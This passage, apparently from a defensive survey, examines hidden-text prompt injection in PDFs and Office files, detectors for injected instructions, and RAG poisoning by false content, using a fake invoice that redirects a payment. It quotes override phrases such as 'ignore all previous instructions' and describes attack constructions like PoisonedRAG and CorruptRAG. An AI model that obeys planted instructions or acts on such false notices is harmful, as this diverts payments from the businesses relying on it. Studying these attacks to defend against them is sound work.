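Li used few documents for each kind of attack, so the percentages are rough, and the differences between products are more informative. The attacks succeeded against the Claude chat assistant in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%. They succeeded against Google's Gemini in 100% of trials and Google's Antigravity in 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the files and inspected their contents, while the two agents that did worst, Codex and Copilot CLI, relied on standard text extraction.

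Another experiment confirmed that the extracted text caused the wrong answers. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the text that markitdown had extracted and a simple question about it. For the four kinds of attack tested this way, all three models gave the attacker's answer every time. When Li replaced the crafted files with clean versions showing the same visible content, the models answered correctly every time. Even a better model can't recover information that the parser has discarded, such as a pressure limit.

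### Attacks on PDFs

PDFs are the more common format for invoices, and their parsers have similar problems. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* identifies 25 ways to make a PDF's text differ from its page. They include hidden text, misleading fonts, changes in reading order, and an accessibility feature that lets a file supply replacement text for what is on the page. The researchers tried all 25 on 16 PDF-processing tools. Every tool produced text that differed from the page for at least nine of them, and Google's PDFium did so for 22.

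They then sent test documents to seven commercial AI services. On each service, between 12 and 21 of the methods worked at least once in ten attempts, and most of these worked at least eight times. None of the 1,260 requests that used versions of the documents with the trick removed produced the attacker's answer. The choice of model again mattered less than the software in front of it. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in ability but were vulnerable to the same 15 methods.

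Initially, none of the 25 methods worked on the Gemini web chat, apparently because it read images of the pages. They still failed with documents of 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of them worked at 120 pages, which suggests that Gemini had switched to extracting text, perhaps to save money. The chat did not notify the user of the change. A company that relies on page images for protection should check that its provider also uses them for long documents.

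Filters for hidden text have also missed some of it. The service for the Kimi K2.6 model removed most hidden paragraphs that stood alone, but it often let through a few hidden characters within a visible line. The test added hidden characters to the end of a visible review code, and the model returned the longer code. A filter that looks for suspicious paragraphs is poorly suited to protecting similarly short text, such as an account number.

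### Hidden text in ordinary files

A pipeline could refuse any file that contains hidden text or other risky features. Li measured how many honest files this would affect, using 2,229 Office files from a research collection and national open-data sites:

| Feature | Format | Share of files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker notes | PowerPoint | 71% |
| Footer | Word | 56% |
| Header | Word | 24% |
| Text box | Word | 12% |
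| Hidden text | Word | 7% |
| Number format that changes the displayed value | Excel | 7% |
| Hidden sheet | Excel | 6% |
| Hidden row | Excel | 5% |
| Text outside the slide | PowerPoint | 5% |

Rejecting every Word file with a footer would mean rejecting more than half of them. Rejecting only the 7% with hidden text would still reject too many honest files. If 1% of files were attacks, as among the résumés Zhang and colleagues studied, a rule against hidden text would flag about seven honest files for each attack it caught.

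Hidden text is a stronger warning sign in PDFs. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* includes a scanner that searches a file's structure for the 25 methods. It found signs of hidden text in 0.48% of 5,000 PDFs from the web and 0.11% of 4,722 academic papers. It also found suspicious fonts in 6.8% of the papers. The researchers checked 30 of those cases, and all were harmless, mostly side effects of academic typesetting software. They recommend responding to such findings by comparing the page with the extracted text rather than rejecting the file.

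### Prism: reconstructing the page

Prism, Li's proposed defence for Office files, works out from the file what a person would see and gives the model only that. The published specification for Office formats determines most of this, including whether text is hidden, whether a footer belongs on the page and how a number format changes a value. Prism collects all the text, removes what is hidden, converts stored values into displayed ones, and joins the remaining text in order. For the budget spreadsheet, this gives 1,000 instead of 1,000,000.

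The specification doesn't settle some details, such as the position of a floating text box, which can depend on the program that opens the file. In these cases Prism renders the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and a model that can read images transcribes the text from each. If the transcriptions agree, Prism uses their order. Otherwise, it flags the passage as ambiguous.

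Prism defeated all five of Li's attacks. It also recovered the correct text from 28 further attack files. Three models answered correctly all 84 times when given that text, and incorrectly all 84 times when given text from ordinary extraction. Li created the 28 files using mechanisms that Prism was built to handle, so the results show that Prism doesn't depend on particular wording or values, but not that it would withstand an attacker looking for new mechanisms.

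The part that reads the specification takes about half a millisecond per document, far less than an ordinary parser. Rendering takes about 12 seconds. Floating text or drawings can require rendering, and they appear in about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and nearly all presentations. A company that receives invoices as Word or Excel files would seldom have to wait for rendering.

Prism can also leave the existing parser in place and report what the parser's output adds or omits compared with the reconstructed page. In this mode it flagged five of 193 harmless files (2.6%), and several of the five did contain a difference, such as text outside a slide.

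The fast part of Prism doesn't yet read text in charts or the printed headers of spreadsheets, and it doesn't handle slide content. It missed text in a half-point font because the specification doesn't define a size below which people can't see text. The rendering step might catch such text, but Li has not tested this. Prism also doesn't handle PDFs, whose specification allows the text to differ from what the page shows.

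### PhantomLint: checking suspicious text against the page

For PDFs and web pages, a tool can render the page and read it back with OCR. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a detector for hidden prompts that does this only where the text already looks suspicious:

1. Split the document into blocks and compare the text with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, using embeddings so that similar wording also matches.
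2. If a block contains a match, find the smallest area of the page that the block occupies.
3. Render that area as an image and run OCR on it.
4. Subtract the words that OCR found from the words in the file. Whatever is left is hidden text.
5. Report a hidden prompt if the leftover words overlap with the suspicious phrase.

The test doesn't depend on how the sender hid the text. White type, tiny type and text under an image all leave words in the file that OCR can't find on the page. OCR can sometimes read type that a person would miss because it is almost the same colour as its background, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first.

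Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. It flagged three, all because of OCR errors. That is a false positive rate of 0.092%, or about nine false alarms per 10,000 harmless invoices if the same rate held. The rate is low partly because OCR, the step most likely to go wrong, runs only on text that resembles a prompt.

PhantomLint also found the hidden prompt in each of 113 real documents and correctly ignored six documents whose prompts were visible. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Murray found most of these documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list. The test was therefore unlikely to include prompts in unfamiliar wording.

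### What PhantomLint's design misses

Step 1 lets through any hidden text that doesn't resemble a prompt. The white row charging €950 for handling contains no suspicious phrase, so PhantomLint would not render that part of the invoice. It would also miss a hidden line that gives only a bank name and an account number. This gap is serious because more than 90% of the hidden injections that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés contained no instruction.

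Removing step 1 and testing every block would catch the handling charge, but perhaps not the account number, because, as Murray notes, the subtraction ignores numbers and punctuation. Ignoring them is reasonable in a tool that looks for prompts, but an invoice check would have to compare digits, and OCR can easily confuse an 8 with a 3.

The subtraction also runs in only one direction. It finds words that are in the file's text but not on the page:

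hidden text = words in the extracted text − words on the page

The €3,000 credit in a text box that the parser skips has the opposite problem. It is on the page but not in the extracted text, so subtracting the page from the text leaves nothing. Finding it requires a second subtraction:

dropped text = words on the page − words in the extracted text

PhantomLint tests for soundness, as defined earlier, but only where the text looks like a prompt, and it doesn't test for completeness. Even doing both subtractions would miss "Client indemnifies Contractor", because the page and the extracted text contain the same three words.

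### Comparing whole pages

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 images of each résumé's pages along with the extracted text, and asked it to find any text that wasn't visible in the images, whether or not it resembled a prompt. They estimate that 92.7% of the résumés flagged this way contained deliberately hidden text. Detectors given only the extracted text did far worse. In a test where 1% of the résumés had injections, PromptGuard caught 5% of the injections, because a hidden list of skills looks like any other list of skills in the extracted text.

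Most of the false alarms came from the model mislabelling visible text as hidden. Zhang and colleagues also built a cheaper detector, which uses rules about size, colour and appearance to find possible hidden text and then runs a model on only those passages. The two methods made different mistakes. Of the 62,029 résumés that both processed, they flagged the same 517, and all 100 of those that the researchers checked by hand were correctly flagged. Of the 85 flagged only by the image comparison, 41 were correctly flagged.

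The study supports its precision figures well but provides little evidence about recall. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither method had flagged and found no hidden injections. A sample of 100 can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%, which would mean about 1,800 missed résumés, more than twice as many as the two methods correctly identified.

The image comparison took about 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé, 134 times as much as the cheaper detector. That adds up for a recruitment company that handles hundreds of thousands of résumés, but a company checking 5,000 supplier invoices at the same price would spend $67, far less than it would lose to a single diverted payment.

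The model in this comparison also looks only for hidden text, not for dropped text. An invoice pipeline could check for both by extracting the four fields twice, once from the parser's text and once from page images, and holding any invoice where the two records disagree. A hidden account number would then cause a mismatch if it affected only the text reading, and a dropped credit would change only one of the totals. Comparing only four fields also avoids most of the false alarms that OCR errors would cause across a whole page. Comparisons of this kind can't catch a false account number printed visibly on the page, which requires an outside record, such as the supplier's earlier invoices.

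### CrackedPDFs: testing detectors fairly

A detector can also learn to recognise hidden text from the structure of a PDF, without rendering the file. But it may instead learn to recognise how the researchers made their attack files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian built CrackedPDFs to expose this problem. It contains 29,322 generated PDFs, of which 9,774 have a hidden instruction. The rest are harmless, and half of them are matched controls made from the same base documents as the attacks, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a layout or subject.

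Their main detector, whose errors on 2,919 test files are reported above, combines the extracted text with structural features of the file, such as the amount of white, tiny or off-page text. Its F1 score was 0.960. Neither kind of evidence was enough alone. The better of two models that used only structural features scored 0.651. PromptGuard, which used only the text, had a recall of 0.252, meaning it missed about three-quarters of the attacks.

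Another text-only model, which weighs how often each word appears, had a perfect score, but the researchers rightly discounted it. They had wrapped every hidden instruction in a fixed marker so they could confirm it was present, and words from the marker were among the model's strongest evidence. A real attacker wouldn't include the marker. The researchers removed it from the text they gave the main detector.

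The researchers also retrained the main detector with randomly shuffled labels, and its performance fell to chance. They take this as evidence of a real signal, but a detector that relied on the marker would also fall to chance, because shuffling breaks the link between the marker and the label. The matched controls are better evidence. The detector scored the attack higher than its control in all 973 test pairs, though this would be weaker evidence if the two versions differed in some way other than the hidden instruction.

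The detector did much worse on some kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training. For acrostics, which spell out a message with the first letters of words or lines, it ranked the attack above its control in only 42.4% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. For attacks that use tiny characters, which were also left out, it ranked every pair correctly but still had a low F1 score. It could tell which file in a pair was more suspicious, but a company that receives one invoice has no matched control to compare it with.

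All the files in CrackedPDFs are synthetic, and every attack is an instruction. The low score for structure alone suggests that the detector depends heavily on wording, so it might well miss a hidden row for handling charges. The acrostics may be less of a worry, because a model extracting four fields from an invoice is unlikely to read down the first letters of its lines. The benchmark measures whether detectors catch an attack, not whether a model would follow it.

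## Classifiers and model-internal signals that look for instructions

Once the parser has extracted the text of the Norvane invoice, a company can search that text for embedded instructions without looking at the page. Detectors that do this are easy to add because they require no changes to the parser or the model. They fall into five types.

| Detector | What it reads | Score | When it flags the text |
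| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | The text | Matches with a list of patterns | At the first match |
| Trained classifier | The text, often 512 tokens at a time | Estimated probability of an attack | Above a threshold, usually 0.5 |
| Language model as scanner | The text and a question about it | "Yes" or "no", or the probability of "yes" | On a "yes", or above a threshold |
| Known-answer test | A small task followed by the text | Whether the model completes the task | When it doesn't |
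| Internal signals | A model's activations or attention | Output of a small classifier, or a share of attention | Above a threshold set on labelled examples |

### How each family decides

Rules match fixed wording, such as "disregard earlier instructions", so an attacker can avoid them by rewording the instruction.

A trained classifier is a small language model that developers have trained on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. Many are versions of a model called DeBERTa. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, set out the calculation. The model turns the text into a list of vectors, one per token. The classifier takes the first vector, *h*, which represents the text as a whole, and multiplies it by a table of learned weights, *W*:

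z = Wᵀh

The classifier gives each input two scores, one for "harmless" and one for "injected", and applies the label with the higher score, which is equivalent to a probability threshold of 0.5. A company can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms or lower it to catch more attacks. The default can perform poorly on both measures. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard caught only 22.8% of attacks at 0.5 and still flagged about 3% of harmless inputs.

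A general-purpose language model can act as a scanner with the right prompt. *Passing the Test You Trained On* gave two small models a user's request and a piece of retrieved text, and asked whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability that the answer began with "yes" rather than "no".

It helps to have a model check for injected instructions separately from its main task. *BrowseSafe++* compared how 15 models behaved when looking for attacks and when carrying out a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model flagged that injection in the separate test. A company could therefore use one model twice, first to scan an invoice for injections and then to extract its fields.

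A known-answer test checks whether the text can distract a model from a simple job. *DataSentinel* (2025) asks a model to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the text that follows. If *g* is the model, *s* the request containing the key *k*, and *x* the document, the rule is:

flag x if k is missing from g(s + x)

The attacker doesn't know the key, so if an instruction takes over the model's output, the key will normally be missing. But a note saying that Norvane has changed banks gives the model no reason to leave out the key, so this test probably wouldn't detect the note.

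Internal-signal detectors use numbers from inside a model as it processes the text. *PIShield* (2025) applies a simple classifier, trained on clean and injected prompts, to the vector for the prompt's last token, so the model doesn't have to write an answer first. *Attention Tracker*, by Hung and colleagues, uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Its score rises when attention moves away from the operator's instruction. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a company has with an open-weight model but not with a commercial one that it reaches over the internet.

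### Ten systems on the same texts

Karunanidhi compared several of these families in August 2026, using 2,751 texts from five collections. One collection mixed direct injections with harmless prompts, another contained indirect injections, and two contained ordinary harmless text. The fifth, NotInject, consists of 339 harmless sentences that contain words detectors associate with attacks. Three of the ten systems were versions of Karunanidhi's own product, Aegis, and one was a control with no protection, which the table omits.

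| System | Direct attacks caught | Indirect attacks caught | NotInject flagged | Ordinary requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rules | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI (DeBERTa) | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| LLM Guard (DeBERTa) | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as scanner | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as scanner | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |
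| Aegis, rules only | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Aegis with GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Aegis with Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

Karunanidhi's summary gives Aegis a recall of 0.832 on indirect injection and a false positive rate of 1.5% on NotInject, but no single version achieved both. The version with 0.832 recall had a 3.5% false positive rate, and the version with the 1.5% rate had a recall of 0.620. All 155 of the second version's detections came from a filter meant to stop passwords and other secrets being stored, because many of the attacks happened to contain strings that looked like login details. The rules written to find injections caught none of the indirect attacks. The filter would be little help to our company, since an instruction to approve an invoice can be written without anything that looks like a password.

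Haiku 4.5 on its own caught more attacks of both kinds than the full Aegis pipeline and flagged the same share of NotInject texts. The case for adding rules is that they are faster, taking tens of microseconds per text compared with about 200 milliseconds for the DeBERTa classifiers. A company can therefore run the rules on every text and send only some texts to a slower scanner.

Prompt Guard 2's score of zero on indirect attacks is partly due to its threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* put attacks from the same source into product names in a simulated shop. With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 caught 58% and 61% of the attacks. The text around the attacks also differed between the two tests, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

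None of these systems checks whether a statement is true, and the full Aegis pipeline let through all 360 of Karunanidhi's planted false memories.

### Harmless text that detectors flag

The DeBERTa detectors' 42.8% figure suggests that they have learned to recognise suspicious words rather than attempts to control a model. Changing the threshold may not fix this. Shire and Kim trained a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of harmless security-related text from public collections. They tried every threshold on three types of detector, with five training runs for each of the two neural types. No setting gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on the security-related text.

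Adding harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples that the researchers had written or selected, but it helped much less with the text from public collections. One of the detectors, a simple word-frequency model, also flagged 25% of harmless legal text, which matters to a company that checks contracts as well as invoices.

Layout can cause false alarms even when the wording is harmless. *Passing the Test You Trained On* ran 15 detectors on the data that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. One detector, PIGuard, gave the highest possible attack score to a message confirming a password change. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of tool outputs in one simulated environment and 67% in another. Removing the field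 names from one set of records reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. An invoice converted to a table of labels and values looks more like these records than like prose.

A detector's results on one benchmark are a poor guide to its results on others. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in the BIPIA benchmark and 2.1% in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also included many of the attacks used in a simulated shop, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the shop attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those it hadn't, so training on an attack didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

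Horizon-Labs' detector performed best on tool outputs. It was trained on text of that form, but not on any of the benchmark attacks. It caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in the shop, and flagged less than 1% of harmless outputs at its default threshold. This is good evidence for training an invoice detector on invoices, although the detector caught only 38% of the BIPIA attacks.

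### Long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on papers, résumés, email threads and code changes running to thousands of tokens or more. Most either flagged nearly every document or missed nearly every attack. A basic known-answer test flagged every harmless document, possibly because its model forgot the key when the text was long. Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless documents, depending on the type, though it flagged no ordinary requests in Karunanidhi's benchmark. *PIShield* raised no false alarms but missed 34% of the attacks in papers and 85% of those in emails.

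Checking one segment at a time seems like an obvious solution, but a long document gives the detector more chances to be wrong. Suppose a detector has a 1% false positive rate per segment and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one segment in a harmless document of 50 segments is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. Smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and no segment size kept both low.

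### Removing an instruction after finding it

Rejecting a whole document because of one bad sentence may be wasteful, so Chen and colleagues tested whether software could remove the sentence and keep the rest. They used two sets of 900 questions with accompanying passages, one with fluent prose from SQuAD and one with messier web text from TriviaQA. They added instructions for phishing, advertising or propaganda at the beginning, middle or end of each passage, using five styles of attack.

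Existing detectors did poorly. Llama 3 8B, used as a scanner, flagged 76% of the harmless web passages. ProtectAI's detector caught fewer than 3% of the attacks in the web text that lacked a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. A new DeBERTa classifier, trained on fluent passages, caught an average of 99.1% of attacks in the web text. It flagged none of the harmless fluent passages but 12.4% of the harmless web passages.

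They tried two ways of removing the instructions:

- **Segment deletion:** split the document into sentences, classify each one, delete those that look injected and join the rest.
- **Extraction:** train a model to copy out the injected instruction, find the longest stretch of the document that matches its output, and delete that.

Segment deletion with the DeBERTa classifier removed between 80% and 100% of instructions, depending on their position and style. With a larger classifier based on Qwen2-1.5B, it removed 95% to 99%. Extraction, also with Qwen2-1.5B, removed at least 95% of instructions at the end of a passage but as few as 42% of those in the middle.

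The researchers then combined detection and removal, and measured how often Llama 3 8B still carried out the attack. For instructions at the end of a passage, which were the most effective, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success rate across the five styles |
| --- | --- |
| None | 47% to 83% |
| Segment deletion | 0.1% to 14.4% |
| Extraction | 0.1% to 3.4% |

The 14.4% came from attacks that include a made-up answer so that the original task appears finished. Extraction was weaker in the middle of a passage, where up to 19% of attacks still succeeded.

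Removal hardly affected normal use. Llama 3 answered 77.8% of questions correctly with no defence, 78.0% with segment deletion and 77.8% with extraction. False alarms did little harm because the software deleted only the suspicious part of a flagged passage, and the answer was usually outside that part.

Deleting flagged text is riskier in an invoice, because one short line may be the only place where the correct account number appears. If the software deletes that line, the record has no account number, or has the attacker's if that appears elsewhere. The software could also delete an instruction to use the account ending in 7730 but leave the number itself in the next segment. Holding a flagged invoice is safer than deleting the flagged text and paying.

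### Detecting an attack or its success

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey asked whether internal signals show that an instruction is present or that it is influencing the model. They divided the attacks described earlier into those the model had followed and those it hadn't, and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless texts. Their measure was *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

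| Signal | Qwen: followed | Qwen: not followed | Gemma: followed | Gemma: not followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *PIShield* | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

J-lens, a method from Anthropic, translates a model's internal state into words it may be about to use, and the researchers looked for words related to attacks. The role probe measures how far the model represents the injected text as if it came from the system prompt. Dong and colleagues trained the exposure probe to detect that an agent has encountered an injection.

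*PIShield* and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, plausibly because a blatant instruction is easy for the model both to recognise and to refuse, while a subtle one produces a weaker signal and has more effect. Attention Tracker was better at detecting attacks that worked, which makes sense because a model has to draw on an instruction to follow it.

The way the researchers built their set of attacks could have contributed to this pattern. They replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that contained an extra directive, so a detector sensitive to that directive would seem to be tracking success. These versions made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% of those on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about the same for both models, so the directive probably doesn't explain it. A study by Qin and colleagues, which Gupta and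 Tembey cite, supports the distinction between detecting an injection and predicting whether it will succeed. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly across six models but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed, while a probe trained to predict success scored 0.953.

Both kinds of signal would be useful for invoices. Even a failed attack is a reason to call Norvane, and a sign that an attack succeeded is a reason to distrust the record. But Gupta and Tembey tested only two mid-sized models with one prompt format and didn't set thresholds, so their results don't show how many false alarms a company would get.

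### D-SCAN: finding the document that dominates an answer

Attention can also show which document an answer relies on. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, present D-SCAN, a detector for RAG systems. It adds up the attention that the words of the answer pay to each retrieved document and divides by the document's length, so that long documents don't dominate automatically. It then converts the results into shares, *w*, that add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

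H = −Σ w log w

Entropy (H) is high when the shares are even and low when one document dominates. With five documents at 20% each, H is 1.61. If one has 80% and the others 5% each, H falls to 0.78. A simple classifier combines H with similar measures for individual tokens to decide whether an attack occurred.

In the tests, the system retrieved five documents per question, and the attacker replaced two of them with documents written to support a false answer. D-SCAN's AUROC on three sets of questions was between 0.83 and 0.93 when it used ten generated answers per question, and between 0.80 and 0.88 when it used one. D-SCAN also worked when the attack failed to change the answer. Ren and colleagues say the attention shares can identify the poisoned document. They show attention concentrating on such documents, but they don't report how often D-SCAN identifies the right one.

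D-SCAN doesn't need the planted text to contain an instruction, which is an advantage over the other detectors here. However, the test questions required evidence from several documents, so legitimate answers spread the model's attention across them. If someone asks for Norvane's bank details, the correct answer may come from one document, so low entropy would be normal. The method also has nothing to compare when the model receives only a single invoice.

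### How many alarms are real

The earlier estimate of precision assumed that 1% of documents were attacks. If only one invoice in 1,000 is an attack:

precision = (recall × 0.001) ÷ (recall × 0.001 + false positive rate × 0.999)

If 100 of 100,000 invoices contained attacks, a detector with near-perfect recall would catch almost all of them. At a 4% false positive rate, the CrackedPDFs detector's rate, it would also flag 3,996 harmless invoices, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. At PhantomLint's rate of 0.092%, it would flag 92 harmless invoices, and about half its alarms would be real. ProtectAI's detector flagged 3.9% of ordinary requests in Karunanidhi's benchmark and caught only 66% of indirect attacks. At those rates, fewer than 2% of its alarms on the invoices would be real.

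For a company checking 5,000 invoices, a 4% false positive rate produces about 200 false alarms alongside five real ones. Staff could review that many, but after dozens of false alarms in a row they might start approving flagged invoices without looking closely.

Most benchmarks are too small to show whether a detector is good enough at this level. Haiku 4.5 flagged none of Karunanidhi's 1,500 ordinary harmless texts, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.2%. At that rate, only about a third of its alarms would be real. A company can get a better estimate by running a detector on several thousand of its own past invoices, which would also show whether their layout causes false alarms.

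### Using a detector against attackers who adapt

Published detectors have generally done badly against *adaptive attackers*, who know the defence and change their attack to get past it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the defences it tested as brittle. A flag is therefore useful evidence of an attack, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that an invoice is safe.

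Retraining a detector on the new attacks can make it unusable. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector that protects web-browsing agents from malicious pop-ups. Before retraining, the attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against two types of agent. Afterwards they never succeeded, but the detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Its false positive rate on legitimate pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 39% for one type of agent and 77% for the other.

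The company should send flagged invoices to an employee and avoid telling senders why it held them, since that would help an attacker practise. Invoices that pass should still have the usual bank account check.

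## False content that contains no instruction

A thief could try to redirect a payment meant for Norvane by adding a notice to the invoice that any AI system reading it must record the account ending in 7730 instead of the one printed above. This is an embedded instruction, and a detector can catch it because honest suppliers don't write that way. The thief could instead add a notice that Norvane has changed banks and its account now ends in 7730, which is poisoned content with no instruction in it.

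### Why wording can't reveal a lie

Honest suppliers change banks and send notices about it. Suppose Norvane really had moved to the account ending in 7730 and had announced this in exactly the same words. A scanner that receives only the text would have to give the true notice and the false one the same score, because they differ only in who owns the account, which can't be determined from the text.

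The argument needs two premises: the scanner has no information beyond the text, and the attacker can write what an honest sender might have written. Where both are true, a larger model or more training data won't help. For notices with the same wording:

recall on false notices = false positive rate on true notices

A scanner that stopped 90% of fraudulent change-of-bank notices would also stop 90% of genuine ones. A company might accept that and hold every such notice until someone has called the supplier, but then the phone call detects the fraud and the scanner only identifies notices about a change of bank.

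*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* cites experiments by Giri and colleagues (2026), in which a checking agent reliably blocked injected instructions but had trouble with edits that swapped one name or value for another. Karunanidhi's screening similarly let through 360 false memories.

The second premise sometimes fails, because attackers make mistakes or can't control the whole document. If an invoice gives one account at the top and another at the bottom, software can detect the contradiction without knowing which account is right. This check is worthwhile, but a thief who writes the whole invoice will print 7730 in both places, and one who can only add text can explain the contradiction by saying that the old account closed on 1 January. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, measured how much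 such cover stories help. Their attack's success rate fell by an average of 18 percentage points when they removed the claim that the false fact was more recent, and by 12 points when they removed the explanation for the change.

Impossible values are another partial exception. An invoice due date of 31 February must be wrong, and the two check digits in an international bank account number expose most typing errors. But the thief's account has to be real to receive the money, so its number passes the check. In other fields, the attacker can choose a plausible value. One false claim in the construction study changed the minimum width of an escape stair from 800 mm to 900 mm, which only someone who knew the regulation would question.

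A model may also know from its training that a statement is false, but this helps only a little. When Liang and colleagues let a system draw on the model's general knowledge as well as its documents, attack success fell by 1 to 6 points. A model is also unlikely to have learned Norvane's account number in training.

Some planted text leaves statistical traces. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *CamoDocs* that many attacks copy the user's question into the planted text, which makes them easy to filter. They present an attack that doesn't copy the question. Such traces come from how the attacker produced the text, so a false statement typed by a person needn't have them.

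### Combining relevance with a false claim

In a RAG system, a false statement has to get through the same retrieval step as an embedded instruction. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a successful attack. The software must retrieve the planted passage for the chosen question, and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the passage. They built each passage from two parts:

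planted passage = text that matches the question + false claim

The researchers had a model write the false claim, then checked in a separate request that a model given only that claim as evidence produced the wrong answer. Finding a claim that worked took about two attempts on average. They used the question itself as the matching text because no other text would be more similar to it. The attacker didn't need access to the search software, the stored documents or the model that would answer.

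The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions in each of three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They also tested the parts separately and compared them with a planted instruction to give the wrong answer. The answering model was Google's PaLM 2, which is long out of date.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
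| False claim only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Instruction containing the question | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| Question and false claim | 97% | 99% | 91% |

On Natural Questions, the false claim alone did better than the instruction even though the software retrieved it less often, so the claim was at least as effective as the instruction once the model received it.

The success rates above 90% depend on a set-up that favours the attacker. The system retrieved five texts per question, and the attacker had planted five for each one. About 4.8 of the five retrieved texts were the attacker's on Natural Questions, and all five were on HotpotQA, so the model had almost no true evidence to weigh against the false.

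### Attacks with a single document

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that planting five texts per question was unrealistic because it takes effort and makes discovery more likely. For most of the 50 ordinary questions they examined, fewer than three of the top five results supported the correct answer, so five planted texts would outnumber the genuine evidence.

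The CorruptRAG attack uses one text that matches the question and says that many documents still give the old answer, but that the latest data confirm a new one. The true documents then seem to support the attacker's story, because they look like the outdated sources it mentions. In a second version, a model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that it can also affect related questions. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) also uses a single document, but this one sets out a complete chain of evidence for the false answer and cites an authority for it.

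*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives CorruptRAG's reported success rates as 86% to 98%. A false change-of-bank notice has the same structure as this attack. It explains why every earlier invoice shows a different account, so a search that returns ten genuine invoices and the one false notice may still produce the thief's account number.

### What later tests found

Later researchers measured lower success rates for the early attacks. Mohanty and colleagues reused the original *PoisonedRAG* passages on the full Natural Questions collection, with different search software and newer models, and 79% of the attacks succeeded.

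*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the early attacks do worse in practice because pipelines cut documents into segments, which can split a planted passage, and because users rarely word a question exactly as the attacker expected. In a test with questions about Harry Potter, the attack from *One Shot Dominance* succeeded 54% of the time, and rewording the questions reduced the success of the earlier attacks by a further 40–50%. Hu and colleagues then trained a small model to write passages that still work after splitting and rewording. One such passage of about 30 words succeeded 88% of the time, and rewording reduced its success by only 7%. It did about as well against other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one of their examples, the system gave a caller the wrong phone number.

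Newer models remain vulnerable. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios against each of five models, and the attack success rate ranged from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4. With only 15 attempts per model, 47% is consistent with a true rate from about 21% to 73%, so the test is a poor basis for ranking the models.

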